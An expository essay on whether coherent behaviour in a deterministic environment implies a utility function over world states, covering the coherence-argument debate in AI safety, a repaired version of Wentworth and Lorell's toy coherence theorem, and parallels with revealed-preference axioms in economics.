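# Does coherent behaviour in one deterministic environment show that an agent has a utility function over world states?

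## The claim and the setting in which it is tested

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome. An agent maximises it by always picking an outcome with the highest number among those it can bring about. When chance is involved, the agent picks the option with the highest average number, called its expected utility. Several theorems in decision theory connect utility functions to consistent choice. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an encyclopaedia-style entry, gives their common form: either an agent's beliefs or behaviour can be viewed as consistent in a certain way, or the agent incurs a certain penalty.

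In the entry's pizza example, an agent chooses onion over pineapple, pineapple over mushroom, and mushroom over onion. No numbers assigned to the three toppings can reproduce those choices, because onion's number would have to be higher than pineapple's, pineapple's higher than mushroom's, and mushroom's higher than onion's. If the agent starts with a slice of pineapple, it pays a penny to switch to onion, then switches for free to mushroom and back to pineapple. It ends up with the slice it began with and one penny less.

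Some writers, mostly on AI, have generalised from cases like this to the claim that an agent with consistent choices acts as if it maximised a utility function over states of the world. A state of the world is how things are at one moment, including any traces of the past that remain, but not the past itself.

### How the dispute arose

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and rationality, made a well-known case for utility functions in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He wanted to give a reason for using expected utility other than academic habit or mathematical convenience. His argument relies on dominated strategies, meaning those that some alternative strictly beats. In one of his examples, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and finishes with 5 apples and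 1 orange. Her first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples to her, and her second only if it is worth at most 2. If she had never traded, she would have had 3 more apples and the same number of oranges.

Yudkowsky generalised from Alice's case that if an agent is not giving up things it wants for nothing, an observer can assign consistent relative values to everything it wants. He also argued that if humans cannot catch a powerful AI defeating its own ends, it will look to them as though it has a consistent utility function. In a footnote he called his demonstrations intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, and he did not offer them as a proof.

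Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2018 that the conclusion is too easy to satisfy. Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* lays out the objection in two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximising some utility function does not show that a system has goals. Shah was asking whether coherence arguments, with no further assumptions, give a reason to expect AI systems that are dangerous because they pursue goals, and he thought they did not.

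Richard Ngo broadly agreed with Shah in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (February 2019). He focused on the word "coherent". The standard axioms apply to preferences that an agent holds at a single time, mostly about choices it will never face, whereas Yudkowsky's argument depends on a property of behaviour observed over time. Ngo tried two definitions, one over world states and one over whole courses of events. He later added a note that he was no longer confident the two definitions were useful, though he still endorsed the general argument.

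Issawiki's *Coherence and goal-directed agency discussion* counts this debate among the "big discussions" in AI safety between 2018 and 2020. It continued after that. Grace replied to Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), and Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), denied that the theorems people cite establish what the argument needs.

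Two posts from 2024 changed the method. In April, John Wentworth's *Coherence of Caches and Agents* complained of widespread confusion about what coherence means for agents and proposed studying very simple notions of it in a very simple setting. In August, he and David Lorell published *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, a short proof that some policies are optimal only if every final state is valued equally. They meant it partly as a reply to the complaint that any system maximises some utility function. It was also a reply to people who say that nobody will ever try to extract pennies from them, since the proof involves no trades and no adversary.

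### Three readings of the claim

People disagree partly because they use the phrase "acts as if it maximised a utility function" for claims of very different strength.

On the bare reading, the claim only describes the agent's behaviour as maximising some function, without specifying what the function is over. Yudkowsky makes this limit explicit in his story of Robert, a hospital administrator with a budget of $100 million who cares only about the number of lives he saves. If Robert saves as many as he can, an observer can find a price per life that accounts for his choices, except where an option is too large for his remaining budget. If no price accounts for them, Robert could have saved more people by spending the same money differently. But suppose he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, with nothing on offer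 in between. Prices of $510,000 and $590,000 then describe his choices equally well. The existence of such a price doesn't show that Robert has a number in his head, and he may find the very idea of one repugnant.

The world-state reading also requires the function to assign its numbers to states of the world, so two courses of events that end in the same state get the same number. An agent that cares about the route, or about what it did along the way, can satisfy the bare reading but not this one.

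On the goal reading, the agent itself contains a utility function, or at least pursues the outcomes that the function ranks highly. DragonGod's 2023 post *Contra "Strong Coherence"* defines strong coherence in two ways. Informally, a strongly coherent system has immutable terminal goals. Semi-formally, its decisions are well described as maximising the expected value of "a single fixed utility function over states". DragonGod presents these as one idea, but a system could fit the semi-formal definition without containing anything that anyone would call a goal.

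It is easy to prove one of these claims and then talk as if one had proved another. A commenter on *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* said that people do this throughout the literature, because the theorems show only that a system can be represented as a utility maximiser, but people then speak as though it would look like one internally. The criticism does not apply to the proof itself, which is about utility over world states in a small, fully specified world.

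### Three rooms and one move

That world is a deterministic environment, technically a deterministic Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states and actions, and the current state and action determine the next state. The agent always knows which state it is in.

An agent is in one of three rooms, A, B or C, and has one move left. It can go directly to either of the other rooms or stay where it is. There are three states (being in A, B or C) and three actions (go to A, B or C), where "going" to the room the agent is already in means staying.

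A *decision point* is a state paired with a time at which the agent must act. The example has three, one for each room. If the agent had two moves instead of one, there would be six, because being in C with two moves left is a different decision point from being in C with one left. The *final state* is the state of the world at the fixed last time, T. In the example, it is the room where the agent ends up.

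A *policy* gives the agent's action for every state and time, including situations it never meets. An agent that starts in C makes one move, from C, but its policy also covers what it would have done in A and B. With three possible actions at each of three decision points, there are 27 policies. An observer who watches a single run from C to A sees the policy's action at only one decision point, which is compatible with nine of the 27. The definitions below depend mostly on the actions the observer does not see.

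A *terminal valuation*, V, gives each final state a number, for instance V(A) = 2, V(B) = 1 and V(C) = 0. In the basic setting, only the final state has value. There is no *incremental reward*, which is value credited before the last time step. Because chance plays no part, only the order of the numbers matters, so the same policies are optimal for 2, 1, 0 as for 100, 1, 0. The *uniform valuation* gives every final state the same number, so every policy is optimal for it.

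The *reachable set* of a decision point contains the final states that some sequence of actions can bring about from there. In the example, the agent can reach A, B and C from every decision point, so each move is a choice among all three rooms. These choices define *revealed preference*. X is revealed to be at least as good as Y if the policy ends in X from some decision point where both are reachable. The definition uses "at least as good" rather than "better" because an agent that goes to A when it could have gone to B may be indifferent between them.

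A valuation *fits* a policy if the policy is optimal for it from every decision point. In the rooms, this means that wherever the agent starts, no room it can reach has a higher number than the room where it ends. The fit is *strict* if the final state the policy reaches is always worth strictly more than every other reachable final state. A policy is *coherent* if at least one non-uniform terminal valuation fits it. Other authors use "coherent" more broadly. Thornley, for example, calls an agent coherent if it can be represented as maximising expected utility, and Ngo starts from the axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which govern preferences among gambles.

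Three of the 27 policies are enough to show the range.

| Policy | Ends in, from A | Ends in, from B | Ends in, from C | Condition on V | A non-uniform V that fits (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go to A | A | A | A | V(A) ≥ V(B) and V(A) ≥ V(C) | 2, 1, 0 |
| Stay put | A | B | C | V(A) = V(B) = V(C) | none |
| Stay in A or B, go from C to A | A | B | A | V(A) = V(B) ≥ V(C) | 1, 1, 0 |

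An agent that always goes to A could have ended in B or C each time, so the only constraint on its utilities is that A must be worth at least as much as either. The agent never ends in B or C, so its behaviour doesn't show how those two compare. Values of 2, 0 and 1 for A, B and C fit as well as 2, 1 and 0, and both make A strictly better than the other two.

The policy of staying put fails, though it looks at least as orderly. From A the agent could have reached B and did not, so V(A) ≥ V(B). From B it could have reached A and did not, so V(B) ≥ V(A), and the two values are equal. The same comparison makes V(B) and V(C) equal, so only a uniform valuation fits the policy. Wentworth and Lorell open their proof with a policy of this kind.

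Nobody has taken money from this agent, and it has not gone round in circles. For any ranking of the rooms that is not flat, some other policy does better, but no single policy does better on all of these rankings, so the agent's strategy is not dominated in the way Alice's is. The agent prefers not to move, and a function that gives one point for staying and none for moving describes its policy completely. The bare reading is therefore true of this agent, but the world-state reading is false unless one counts the flat valuation, because "did not move" is a fact about the route, and the final room doesn't show whether the agent moved.

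The policy that stays in A or B but leaves C for A lies between these cases. Its choices in A and B force V(A) = V(B), as before. But it never ends in C, so C may be worth less. The valuation 1, 1, 0 therefore fits, and the policy is coherent. It has no strict fit, because that would need V(A) > V(B) for the choice in A and V(B) > V(A) for the choice in B.

None of this bears yet on the goal reading. Imagine two machines that always go to room A. One follows a list of three entries, each saying "go to A". The other stores the values 2, 1 and 0 for the rooms and searches for the highest-valued room it can reach. They have the same policy, so the same valuations fit both. If someone blocked room A, the searching machine would go to B, but the machine with the list would still try to go to A.

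Two questions remain. In any deterministic environment, for which policies is there a non-uniform V that fits? When there is one, what can we conclude from it about the agent beyond that environment and that V?

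## The theorem and its proof

In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell consider a deterministic environment in which only the final state has value. They claim that some policies, such as that of the earlier agent that stays put, are optimal only if every final state has the same value. They also claim that these are exactly the policies with inconsistent revealed preferences "transitively between all final states".

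Justifying the word "exactly" takes more work because it requires a proof in both directions. Wentworth and Lorell's argument that enough inconsistency forces a uniform valuation is sound, but their argument that any less inconsistency allows a non-uniform one has a gap, which is easy to repair.

### Values before the last step

V gives numbers only to final states, but an agent with moves left also needs to know how good its present position is. Write V[S,t] for the highest final value the agent can still obtain from state S at time t. At the last time, T, this is simply V(S). At every earlier time,

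V[S,t] = max V[S′,t+1],

where the maximum runs over the states S′ that the agent can reach from S in one step. Working backwards from the last time in this way is a form of dynamic programming.

Suppose one-way doors lead from room A to room B, from B to C, and from C to A. In each room, the agent can stay or go through the door to the next room. Let V(A) = 2, V(B) = 1 and V(C) = 0.

| Room | Value at the last time | Value with one move left | Value with two moves left |
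|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

C is the worst room to end in, but with one move left it is as good as A, because the agent can step from C into A. B is worth only 1 with one move left, because the agent can only stay in B or move to C. With two moves left, B is worth 2, because the agent can go through C to A.

A policy is optimal from every decision point if and only if it always moves to a next state with the highest value at the next time. Suppose it always does. With one move left, it obtains the best final state within reach. With two moves left, it moves to a next state with the highest value and then obtains that value, because its last move is optimal. The same argument applies to each earlier move. Conversely, if at some time t it moves to a state S′ although another next state has a higher value, it can obtain at most V[S′,t+1], so it ends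 with less than it could have had. In the ring, an optimal agent in B with two moves left has to go to C, the room with the lowest final value, because if it stays in B it can end with 1 at most.

### From a reversal to an equality

An observer who doesn't know V can still work out some constraints on it from the policy. Suppose the agent can step to either A or B from each of two different states at time t−1, and the policy goes to A from one and to B from the other. Wentworth and Lorell call this an inconsistent revealed preference between A and B at time t. A shorter name is a *reversal*. If the policy is optimal, the choice of A requires V[A,t] ≥ V[B,t] and the choice of B requires V[B,t] ≥ V[A,t], so V[A,t] = V[B,t].

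A and B may only be stops along the way. Write FINAL(A,t) for the final state in which the policy ends if it is in A at time t. An optimal policy obtains the highest value available to it, so V[A,t] is the value of FINAL(A,t), and V[B,t] is the value of FINAL(B,t). It follows that

V(FINAL(A,t)) = V(FINAL(B,t)).

If the policy reaches the same final state from A and B, this imposes no constraint. If it reaches different final states, those two states must have the same value.

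For example, suppose an agent has two moves in a building with a west gate and an east gate. From either gate it can go to the hall or the garden. The hall leads to the library and the kitchen, and the garden leads only to the summerhouse. From the west gate the agent goes to the hall and then the library, and from the east gate it goes to the garden and then the summerhouse. If this policy is optimal, the hall and the garden have the same value with one move left, so the library and the summerhouse have the same final value. The kitchen can have a lower value.

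If one reversal gives V(X) = V(Y) and another gives V(Y) = V(Z), then V(X) = V(Z), even if the agent never has to choose between X and Z. Wentworth and Lorell call this a transitively inconsistent preference between X and Z. When chains of such equalities link all the final states, V must be uniform, which proves one direction of the theorem.

For the converse, Wentworth and Lorell sort the final states into classes, putting two states in the same class when the equalities link them. If the policy ever ends in one class when it could have ended in another, the class where it ends must rank at least as high. If the agent never faces a choice between two classes, they can go in either order. Wentworth and Lorell then assert that these preferences between classes never form a cycle, because "any cycle would be another inconsistent preference". If so, the classes can be arranged in a line where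 each class comes after every class it is revealed to be preferred to (a topological sort). Each class's value is its position in the line. From every decision point, the policy then ends in the highest-valued class it can reach, so the valuation fits. If there are at least two classes, the valuation isn't uniform.

The converse therefore depends on the claim about cycles. Wentworth had dealt with a cycle explicitly a few months earlier.

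### Caches and local checks

In April 2024, Wentworth had approached the subject through caches. A cache is a table in which a program stores results so that it doesn't have to compute them twice. In the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on), each number from the third onwards is the sum of the two before it. If a cache of the sequence has 3, 5 and 11 in neighbouring places, a reader can tell without looking at any other entry that at least one of the three is wrong. Wentworth calls a cache coherent when the entries in every small group are related as they should be. If a coherent cache of the Fibonacci sequence also has the right first two entries, all its entries are right.

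A table of the values V[S,t] works in the same way. In Wentworth's example, a player holds a whole number between 0 and 99 and has ten turns to change it, and only the last number counts for the score. From 23, the player can go to 22, 23, 25 or 70. The entry for 23 at turn 5 must equal the highest of the entries for those four numbers at turn 6, so checking it takes five entries. If all such equations hold, and the last column matches the scores, then every entry is the best score the player can still get. A player who always moves to the reachable number with the highest entry will get that score.

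The scores appear only in the last column, and the equations linking the earlier columns are the same whatever the player wants. An observer can therefore test a table for coherence without knowing the player's goal. Wentworth concluded that if a system acts on a table that breaks these equations, it doesn't maximise any utility function over end states.

An incoherent table can still produce a coherent policy. If we add 5 to every entry for turn 6 in a correct table, the equations that involve turn 6 fail. But the order of the entries within turn 6 doesn't change, so the player makes the same moves, and they are still optimal. This is a good reason to test the policy directly.

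Wentworth did this too, with a policy that chooses a cookie over pizza, pizza over a carrot, and a carrot over a cookie. On one of his two readings, an agent that is indifferent has to randomise, so a definite choice reveals a strict preference. The cookie would then have to be worth more than itself, and no values fit. On his other reading, the agent may break ties as it likes, and the choices give

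V(cookie) ≥ V(pizza) ≥ V(carrot) ≥ V(cookie).

All three must then have the same value, though other outcomes may have different values. The example contains no reversal (the policy never chooses pizza over a cookie, for instance), but a cycle of three forces an equality just as a reversal does.

### A cycle with no reversal

In the August proof, Wentworth and Lorell defined an inconsistency as a reversal between two options. This definition leaves something out, as the earlier ring of three rooms shows when the agent has one move. From A it can end in A or B, from B in B or C, and from C in C or A. With two possible actions in each of three rooms, there are eight policies.

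| Ends in, from A | Ends in, from B | Ends in, from C | Non-uniform valuation that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | C | none |
| A | B | A | A highest, then B, then C |
| A | C | C | C highest, then A, then B |
| A | C | A | A highest, then C, then B |
| B | B | C | B highest, then C, then A |
| B | B | A | B highest, then A, then C |
| B | C | C | C highest, then B, then A |
| B | C | A | none |

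A reversal requires two decision points that offer the same pair, and here each pair is offered in only one room, so none of the eight policies can contain a reversal. Taken literally, the theorem therefore implies that each policy has a non-uniform valuation that fits it. Six of them do, one for each strict order of the rooms. But if the agent always stays, then V(A) ≥ V(B), V(B) ≥ V(C) and V(C) ≥ V(A), so the three values are equal and only a uniform valuation fits. If it always moves on, the inequalities are reversed and the values are again equal.

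The theorem is therefore false if "inconsistent" is used as the proof defines it. It is true if a cycle of any length also counts as an inconsistency, which Wentworth and Lorell tacitly assume in their last step, when they rule out cycles between classes. Either way, some policies fit only the uniform valuation, and the proof that enough reversals force the valuation to be uniform is sound.

Extending the definition to cycles of three would not be enough. A ring of n rooms with one move left has 2ⁿ policies. Always staying and always moving on still fit only the uniform valuation, and the only cycle in either policy runs through all n rooms. With ten rooms, someone who checked every set of nine rooms would find no cycle. So no check of a fixed size will find every incoherent policy, although one can check a table of values a few entries at a time.

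The definition leaves out another case, because it compares only decisions made at the same time. Suppose that, with two moves left, an agent could end in X or Y and ends in X. In another state, with one move left, it could end in either and ends in Y. If the agent is maximizing V in both cases, then V(X) = V(Y), but its choices need not include a reversal at any single time.

### The repaired statement

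Comparing final states directly fixes both omissions. For a given policy, we draw an arrow from one final state X to a different final state Y whenever the policy reveals X to be at least as good as Y at some decision point, no matter when that point occurs. A valuation V fits the policy only if V(X) ≥ V(Y) for every arrow from X to Y.

There are no other requirements, because whether V fits depends only on how the final state the policy reaches compares with the other final states within reach, and each of those comparisons corresponds to an arrow. So V fits exactly when V(X) ≥ V(Y) for every arrow, and the fit is strict exactly when V(X) > V(Y) for every arrow. The rest of the proof does not use the values at earlier times.

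Suppose there are at least two final states and finitely many of them. The repaired theorem is:

- A non-uniform valuation fits the policy if and only if the arrows do not connect every final state to every other in both directions.
- A strict fit exists if and only if there is no cycle of arrows among distinct final states.

Here "connect" includes paths of several arrows.

A non-uniform V can fit only if the arrows provide no path from some final state to another. If every final state can be reached from every other, then any two of them, X and Y, are connected by paths in both directions. Values never rise along a path of arrows, so the path from X to Y gives V(X) ≥ V(Y), and the path back gives V(Y) ≥ V(X). All final states therefore have the same value, so V is uniform.

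Now suppose that for some X and Y no path leads from X to Y. Let X and every final state reachable from X by following arrows have value 0, and let all other final states have value 1. This valuation isn't uniform, because X gets 0 and Y gets 1. It fits unless some arrow leads from a state worth 0 to a state worth 1. No arrow does, because any state that an arrow leads to from a state worth 0 is also reachable from X, and so is worth 0.

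A strict fit is impossible if the arrows contain a cycle, because the cycle would require V(X) > … > V(X). If there is no cycle, start at any final state and follow the arrows. The path can't revisit a state, and there are only finitely many states, so it ends at one with no outgoing arrow. Give that state the value 0 and delete it, along with the arrows into it. The remaining arrows still contain no cycle, so repeat with the values 1, 2 and so on until no states are left. Whenever an arrow leads from X to Y, Y is deleted before X, so V(X) > V(Y).

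The arrows also account for the three policies from the fully connected rooms, where every room leads directly to every other. Always going to A gives arrows out of A and none into it. Staying put gives arrows in both directions between every pair. If the agent stays in A or B but leaves C for A, there is a cycle between A and B, and no arrow leaves C.

Cycles can be long, but finding them takes little computation. Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2016), in *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, suggest using Warshall's algorithm to find them in data on people's choices. The algorithm finds which points are connected by a path, and at each step it lets paths pass through one more point.

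Wentworth and Lorell add that their result extends to policies that are only approximately optimal. If the final value may fall short of the best available by at most ε, an arrow from X to Y requires only V(X) ≥ V(Y) − ε, and a reversal allows the two values to differ by up to ε. Longer cycles constrain the values less. In the ring of three rooms with one move left, an agent that always stays is within ε of optimal for the values 0, ε and 2ε, because no move would raise the final value by more than ε. In a ring of n rooms, the values can differ by up to (n − 1)ε.

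### The weak and strong axioms

Economists had encountered the difference between reversals and longer cycles decades earlier, in the theory of consumer choice. In 1938 Paul Samuelson tried to rebuild that theory without the concept of utility, using what became known as the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this axiom, a person who buys one bundle of goods when they could have afforded another never buys the second when they could have afforded the first.

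Bossert and Suzumura (2009), in *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, recount that Samuelson derived almost all the standard restrictions on demand from this axiom, but suspected that he would also have to exclude contradictions along chains of three or more choices. Houthakker (1950), in *Revealed Preference and the Utility Function*, supplied the stronger condition and proved that it entails an ordinal utility function, one in which only the order of the numbers matters. Under Samuelson's version of the condition, the strong axiom, if choices reveal A to be better than B, B better than C, and so on down to Z, then no choice reveals Z to be better than A. Samuelson had wanted to replace utility theory, but his own theory ended up equivalent to it.

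Wakker (1989), in *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Revealed Preference*, draws revealed preferences as arrows between alternatives, much as above. For someone who picks a single option from every menu, the weak axiom rules out cycles of length two and the strong axiom rules out cycles of every length. We can apply this to a policy by treating each decision point as a separate choice, with the reachable set as the menu and the final state as the option picked. The strong axiom then holds exactly when the policy has a strict fit. Coherence, in the sense of having some non-uniform fit, matches neither axiom.

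| Policy | Weak axiom | Strong axiom | Coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected rooms: always go to A | holds | holds | yes |
| Fully connected rooms: stay in A or B, go from C to A | fails | fails | yes |
| Fully connected rooms: stay put | fails | fails | no |
| Ring with one move left: stay put | holds | fails | no |

A policy can break the weak axiom and still be coherent, because a cycle is compatible with coherence if it leaves some final state out of the tie. Staying put in the ring satisfies the weak axiom but is not coherent. *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice* (Border, 2012) uses the same pattern of choices as an example: x from the menu {x, y}, y from {y, z}, and z from {x, z}. A preference relation can generate these choices, but no transitive one can.

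### Which menus are on offer

In 1959 Kenneth Arrow proved that the weak axiom is enough if the chooser faces every menu of two and three options. Suppose a person picks one option from each menu, never reverses a choice, and has chosen X over Y and Y over Z. When offered all three, the person must pick X, because picking Y would reverse the choice of X over Y, and picking Z would reverse the choice of Y over Z. This reveals X to be at least as good as Z. We can therefore drop Y from any longer cycle that contains these steps and still have a cycle. Repeating this leaves a cycle of two options, which is a reversal and so contradicts the assumption. Wakker uses a similar shortcut to prove the general case, in which the chooser may accept several options from one menu.

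With one move left in the ring, the agent can choose between any two rooms, depending on where it is, but never among all three. With two moves left, it can end in any room from anywhere. Suppose it still stays put whenever it has one move left. If it ends in A when it has two moves left, it passes up C, but with one move left in C it passes up A. Ending in B gives the same conflict with A, and ending in C gives it with B. Whichever room it ends in, the agent ranks some pair of final states both ways.

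Samuelson's consumers face a different kind of menu, set by prices and incomes. Rose proved in 1958 that the weak and strong axioms agree when there are only two goods, and Gale found a counterexample with more than two in 1960. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock, in *Transitivity of preferences*, gave the exact condition for the two axioms to agree. They divide each budget's prices by the amount the consumer spends and compare the resulting price lists three at a time. In every trio, some weighted average of two lists must be at least as high as the third for every good, or at most as high for every good. One can check this from prices and spending, without knowing what anyone bought.

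Economists have disagreed about whether it is reasonable to assume that all small menus are available. Border explains that a theorem with this assumption is no use for testing a theory against recorded purchases, because the records contain only a limited number of budgets. Amartya Sen replied that if consistency is an assumption about the chooser, there is no reason to apply it only to the menus that a market produces. The first position is the relevant one for an agent in a fixed environment, because the environment determines which sets are reachable, and these may leave out the menu that would expose a cycle.

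The closest economic counterpart to the repaired theorem is therefore Richter's result in *Revealed Preference Theory* (1966), whose condition, the congruence axiom, applies to any collection of menus. If a chain of choices reveals X to be at least as good as Y, and a person chooses Y from a menu that also contains X, then X must be among the options chosen from that menu too. Choices satisfy this axiom exactly when there is a complete and transitive preference under which the options chosen from each menu are exactly the best ones on it.

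Richter's chooser can take several options from one menu, so whether an agent satisfies the congruence axiom can depend on how we count its decisions. An agent that stays put in the fully connected rooms faces the menu of A, B and C three times and ends in a different room each time. Border considers someone who has a burrito on Monday, pasta on Tuesday and sushi on Wednesday in the same cafeteria. One could say that this person chose all three from one menu. If we pool the agent's decisions in the same way, it chooses all three rooms and satisfies the axiom by treating them as equally good. If we count each decision separately, as the theorem does, the choices reverse one another. Either way, the only terminal valuation that fits is the uniform one.

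Nishimura and colleagues make a related distinction. A preference rationalises a set of choices if every chosen option is among the best available, and strictly rationalises them if, in addition, every best option is chosen. They point out that complete indifference rationalises any choices, so the weaker notion rules nothing out unless the preference is restricted. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem restricts it by excluding the uniform valuation.

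## The uniform valuation and others nearly as empty

The uniform valuation fits every policy, so for any agent, some terminal valuation fits. The definition of optimality doesn't exclude the uniform valuation, so we have to exclude it explicitly. Even then, the claim that some valuation fits may still be nearly empty, because a valuation can assign the same value almost everywhere without being uniform.

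### Two rules for ties

Wentworth's two readings of his cookie example amount to two rules for ties. If an agent must randomise between tied options, the uniform valuation doesn't fit any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation. If the agent may break ties however it likes, as in the August theorem, we have to exclude the uniform valuation separately.

The randomising rule excludes too much once the agent has more than one move. Suppose the fully connected rooms have values 2, 1 and 0, and the agent always goes to A. With one move left, A is the only best option. With two moves left, all three rooms are equally good next steps, because the agent can reach A from any of them on its last move. The rule then requires the agent to pick its next room at random, so going straight to A breaks the rule. The same happens with any other values, so no deterministic policy passes. A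 strict fit avoids this problem because it compares final states and ignores the route.

Asking for a strict fit is equivalent to asking for a fit that gives every final state a different number. If all the numbers differ, the final state an optimal agent reaches is strictly better than the others within reach. Conversely, if a strict fit exists, the procedure in the proof of the repaired theorem removes final states one at a time and gives each a different number.

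Economists exclude more than the uniform valuation. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) sets out Afriat's theorem, the standard test of whether a list of purchases maximises some utility function. The theorem concerns locally nonsatiated functions, under which every bundle of goods has a strictly better one nearby, so it excludes any function with even one flat region. Prices can then reveal strict preferences, because a shopper who buys one bundle when another costs less strictly prefers the one she bought. Rooms have no prices and no slightly better versions nearby, so choosing one room over another shows only that the chosen room is at least as good.

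### Counting the policies

Suppose an agent has one move left and can reach all n rooms from any of them. It has n possible actions in each room, so there are nⁿ policies. The agent could always have ended in any other room, so for its policy to be optimal, every room it ever ends in must have the highest value.

- If it ends in a different room from each start, every room is the final state from some start, and only the uniform valuation fits. These policies are the permutations of the rooms, and there are n! of them (n × (n − 1) × … × 1).
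- If it ends in the same room from every start, that room can be strictly better than the rest. There are n such policies, and no others have a strict fit.
- In all remaining cases, a valuation fits if it gives 1 to every room the agent ever ends in and 0 to the others.

| Rooms | Policies | Only the uniform valuation fits | Strict fit | In between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 6 (22%) | 3 | 18 |
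| 4 | 256 | 24 (9.4%) | 4 | 228 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 120 (3.8%) | 5 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 3,628,800 (0.036%) | 10 | 9,996,371,190 |

With ten rooms, the theorem implies that fewer than one policy in 2,700 is incoherent. Extra moves don't change the proportions. Whatever the agent does earlier, it ends in one of the rooms that its last-move actions lead to, so the earlier decision points add no new final states and no new constraints.

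Almost all policies fall in the last column, and the valuations that fit them explain very little. For example, valuing A, B and C at 1, 1 and 0 fits an agent that goes from A to B, and from B or C to A. These values explain why the agent never ends in C, but not why it swaps A for B or B for A. We also obtained them by listing the rooms where the agent ends and calling those rooms good. If we pick a policy at random in a ten-room environment, the probability that no start leads to a given room is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so on average six or seven of the ten rooms tie for best.

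We can measure how little such a fit tells us by counting the policies that the same valuation would fit. If m of the n rooms tie for best, the agent may go to any of the m from each of n starts, so mⁿ of the nⁿ possible policies are optimal. With ten rooms and no tie for best, only one policy is optimal. With five rooms tied, about 0.1% of policies are optimal, and with nine tied, about 35% are. A valuation that more than a third of all possible agents maximise is hardly better evidence of a purpose than the uniform one. *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* starts from a similar problem, that one reward function can have many optimal policies and one policy can be optimal for many reward functions, and replaces the yes-or-no question with a graded measure.

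Any permutation also becomes coherent if we change where the agent ends up from just one starting room. For example, suppose an agent stays put in nine of ten rooms but leaves the tenth for the first. It never ends in the tenth, so a valuation that gives 0 to the tenth and 1 to the rest fits its behaviour.

These percentages count every policy equally, and no designer or learning process picks policies that way. They also depend on the environment. In a ring of ten rooms with one move left, the only incoherent policies are to stay in every room and to move on from every room. The other 1,022 policies all have a strict fit, so the in-between group is empty. Most policies are again coherent, but here it is because the agent faces so few comparisons.

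### Policies that are nearly optimal

Wentworth and Lorell claim that the theorem extends to approximately optimal policies. Whether it does depends on the environment and on how we count the agent's errors.

Approximate optimality depends on the size of the values as well as their order. A shortfall of 0.01 is negligible if the values run from 0 to 1, but the largest possible if they run from 0 to 0.01. So let the best final state be worth 1 and the worst 0. If the agent may fall short by up to ε, a chain of k reversals allows a difference of up to kε. Once kε reaches 1, the chain no longer restricts the values.

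In the fully connected rooms, the chains are short. Given any two rooms, an agent that stays put chooses whichever one it is already in, so their values can differ by at most ε. The approximate result is therefore nearly as strong as the exact one.

In a long ring, a valuation that is far from uniform can come close to fitting. Suppose the ring has 101 rooms, numbered from 0 to 100 in the direction of the doors, and the agent has one move left and always moves on. Only a uniform valuation fits exactly, as in the smaller rings. Now let V(i) = 1 − i/100. From each of the rooms 0 to 99, moving on gives the agent 0.01 less than staying would. From room 100 it moves to room 0, the best room. The agent therefore misses the best available value by at most 0.01 from any start, although the values range from 0 to 1. An observer who allowed for errors of 1% would conclude that this agent wants to be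 in low-numbered rooms, even though it always leaves room 0.

If the agent has more moves, it matters whether ε limits the total shortfall or the shortfall at each step. Wentworth and Lorell mention both options without choosing one. Suppose the agent starts in room 0 with 100 moves left. By always moving on it ends in room 100, losing the entire value of 1 in 100 steps of 0.01. The valuation still approximately fits if we allow an error of 0.01 per step, but not if we allow only 0.01 in total. Under the total limit, no valuation that is far from uniform fits. With 100 moves the agent can reach every room, and it always ends in the room just behind the one where it started. Every room is therefore its final state from some start, so every room's value must lie within 0.01 of the best. The theorem thus extends to approximate optimality if ε limits the total and the agent has time to reach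 every state, but not if ε limits each step, because a long enough ring is then a counterexample.

Economists have had similar trouble measuring consistency. Andrews describes the critical cost efficiency index as the largest factor, up to 1, by which every budget can be multiplied so that a person's purchases no longer contradict one another. The index can equal 1 even when the purchases are inconsistent, if a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the chosen one. Measures of how much money an adversary could extract from the person are positive exactly when the purchases are inconsistent, but they can jump when a purchase changes slightly.

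### Indifference and preferential gaps

An agent that stays put in each of the three rooms may be indifferent between them. Or it may not rank them at all, even as equal, and just have a habit of keeping what it has.

Thornley relies on this distinction in *There are no coherence theorems*. The completeness axiom requires that, for any two options, an agent finds one at least as good as the other. An indifferent agent satisfies the axiom because it finds each option at least as good as the other. If an agent finds neither at least as good as the other, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap and violates the axiom.

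He tests for a gap by slightly improving one of the options. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But a person who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be undecided when the egg comes with a dollar.

The three rooms don't allow such a test, because no room is a slightly improved version of another. We can build an environment that does, in which the final states are having the egg, having the album, and having the egg plus a dollar. The agent has one move left, and the state includes the current offer. Both agents below keep what they have when they don't prefer the alternative.

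| Agent has | Offer | Agent with a gap ends with | Indifferent agent ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| egg | album | egg | egg |
| album | egg | album | album |
| album | egg plus a dollar | album | egg plus a dollar |
| egg | egg plus a dollar | egg plus a dollar | egg plus a dollar |

For the indifferent agent, a valuation fits if it gives 1 to the egg plus a dollar and 0 to the other two. For the agent with a gap, the first, third and fourth rows require

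V(egg) ≥ V(album) ≥ V(egg plus a dollar) ≥ V(egg),

so only the uniform valuation fits, although this agent takes the extra dollar whenever it already has the egg.

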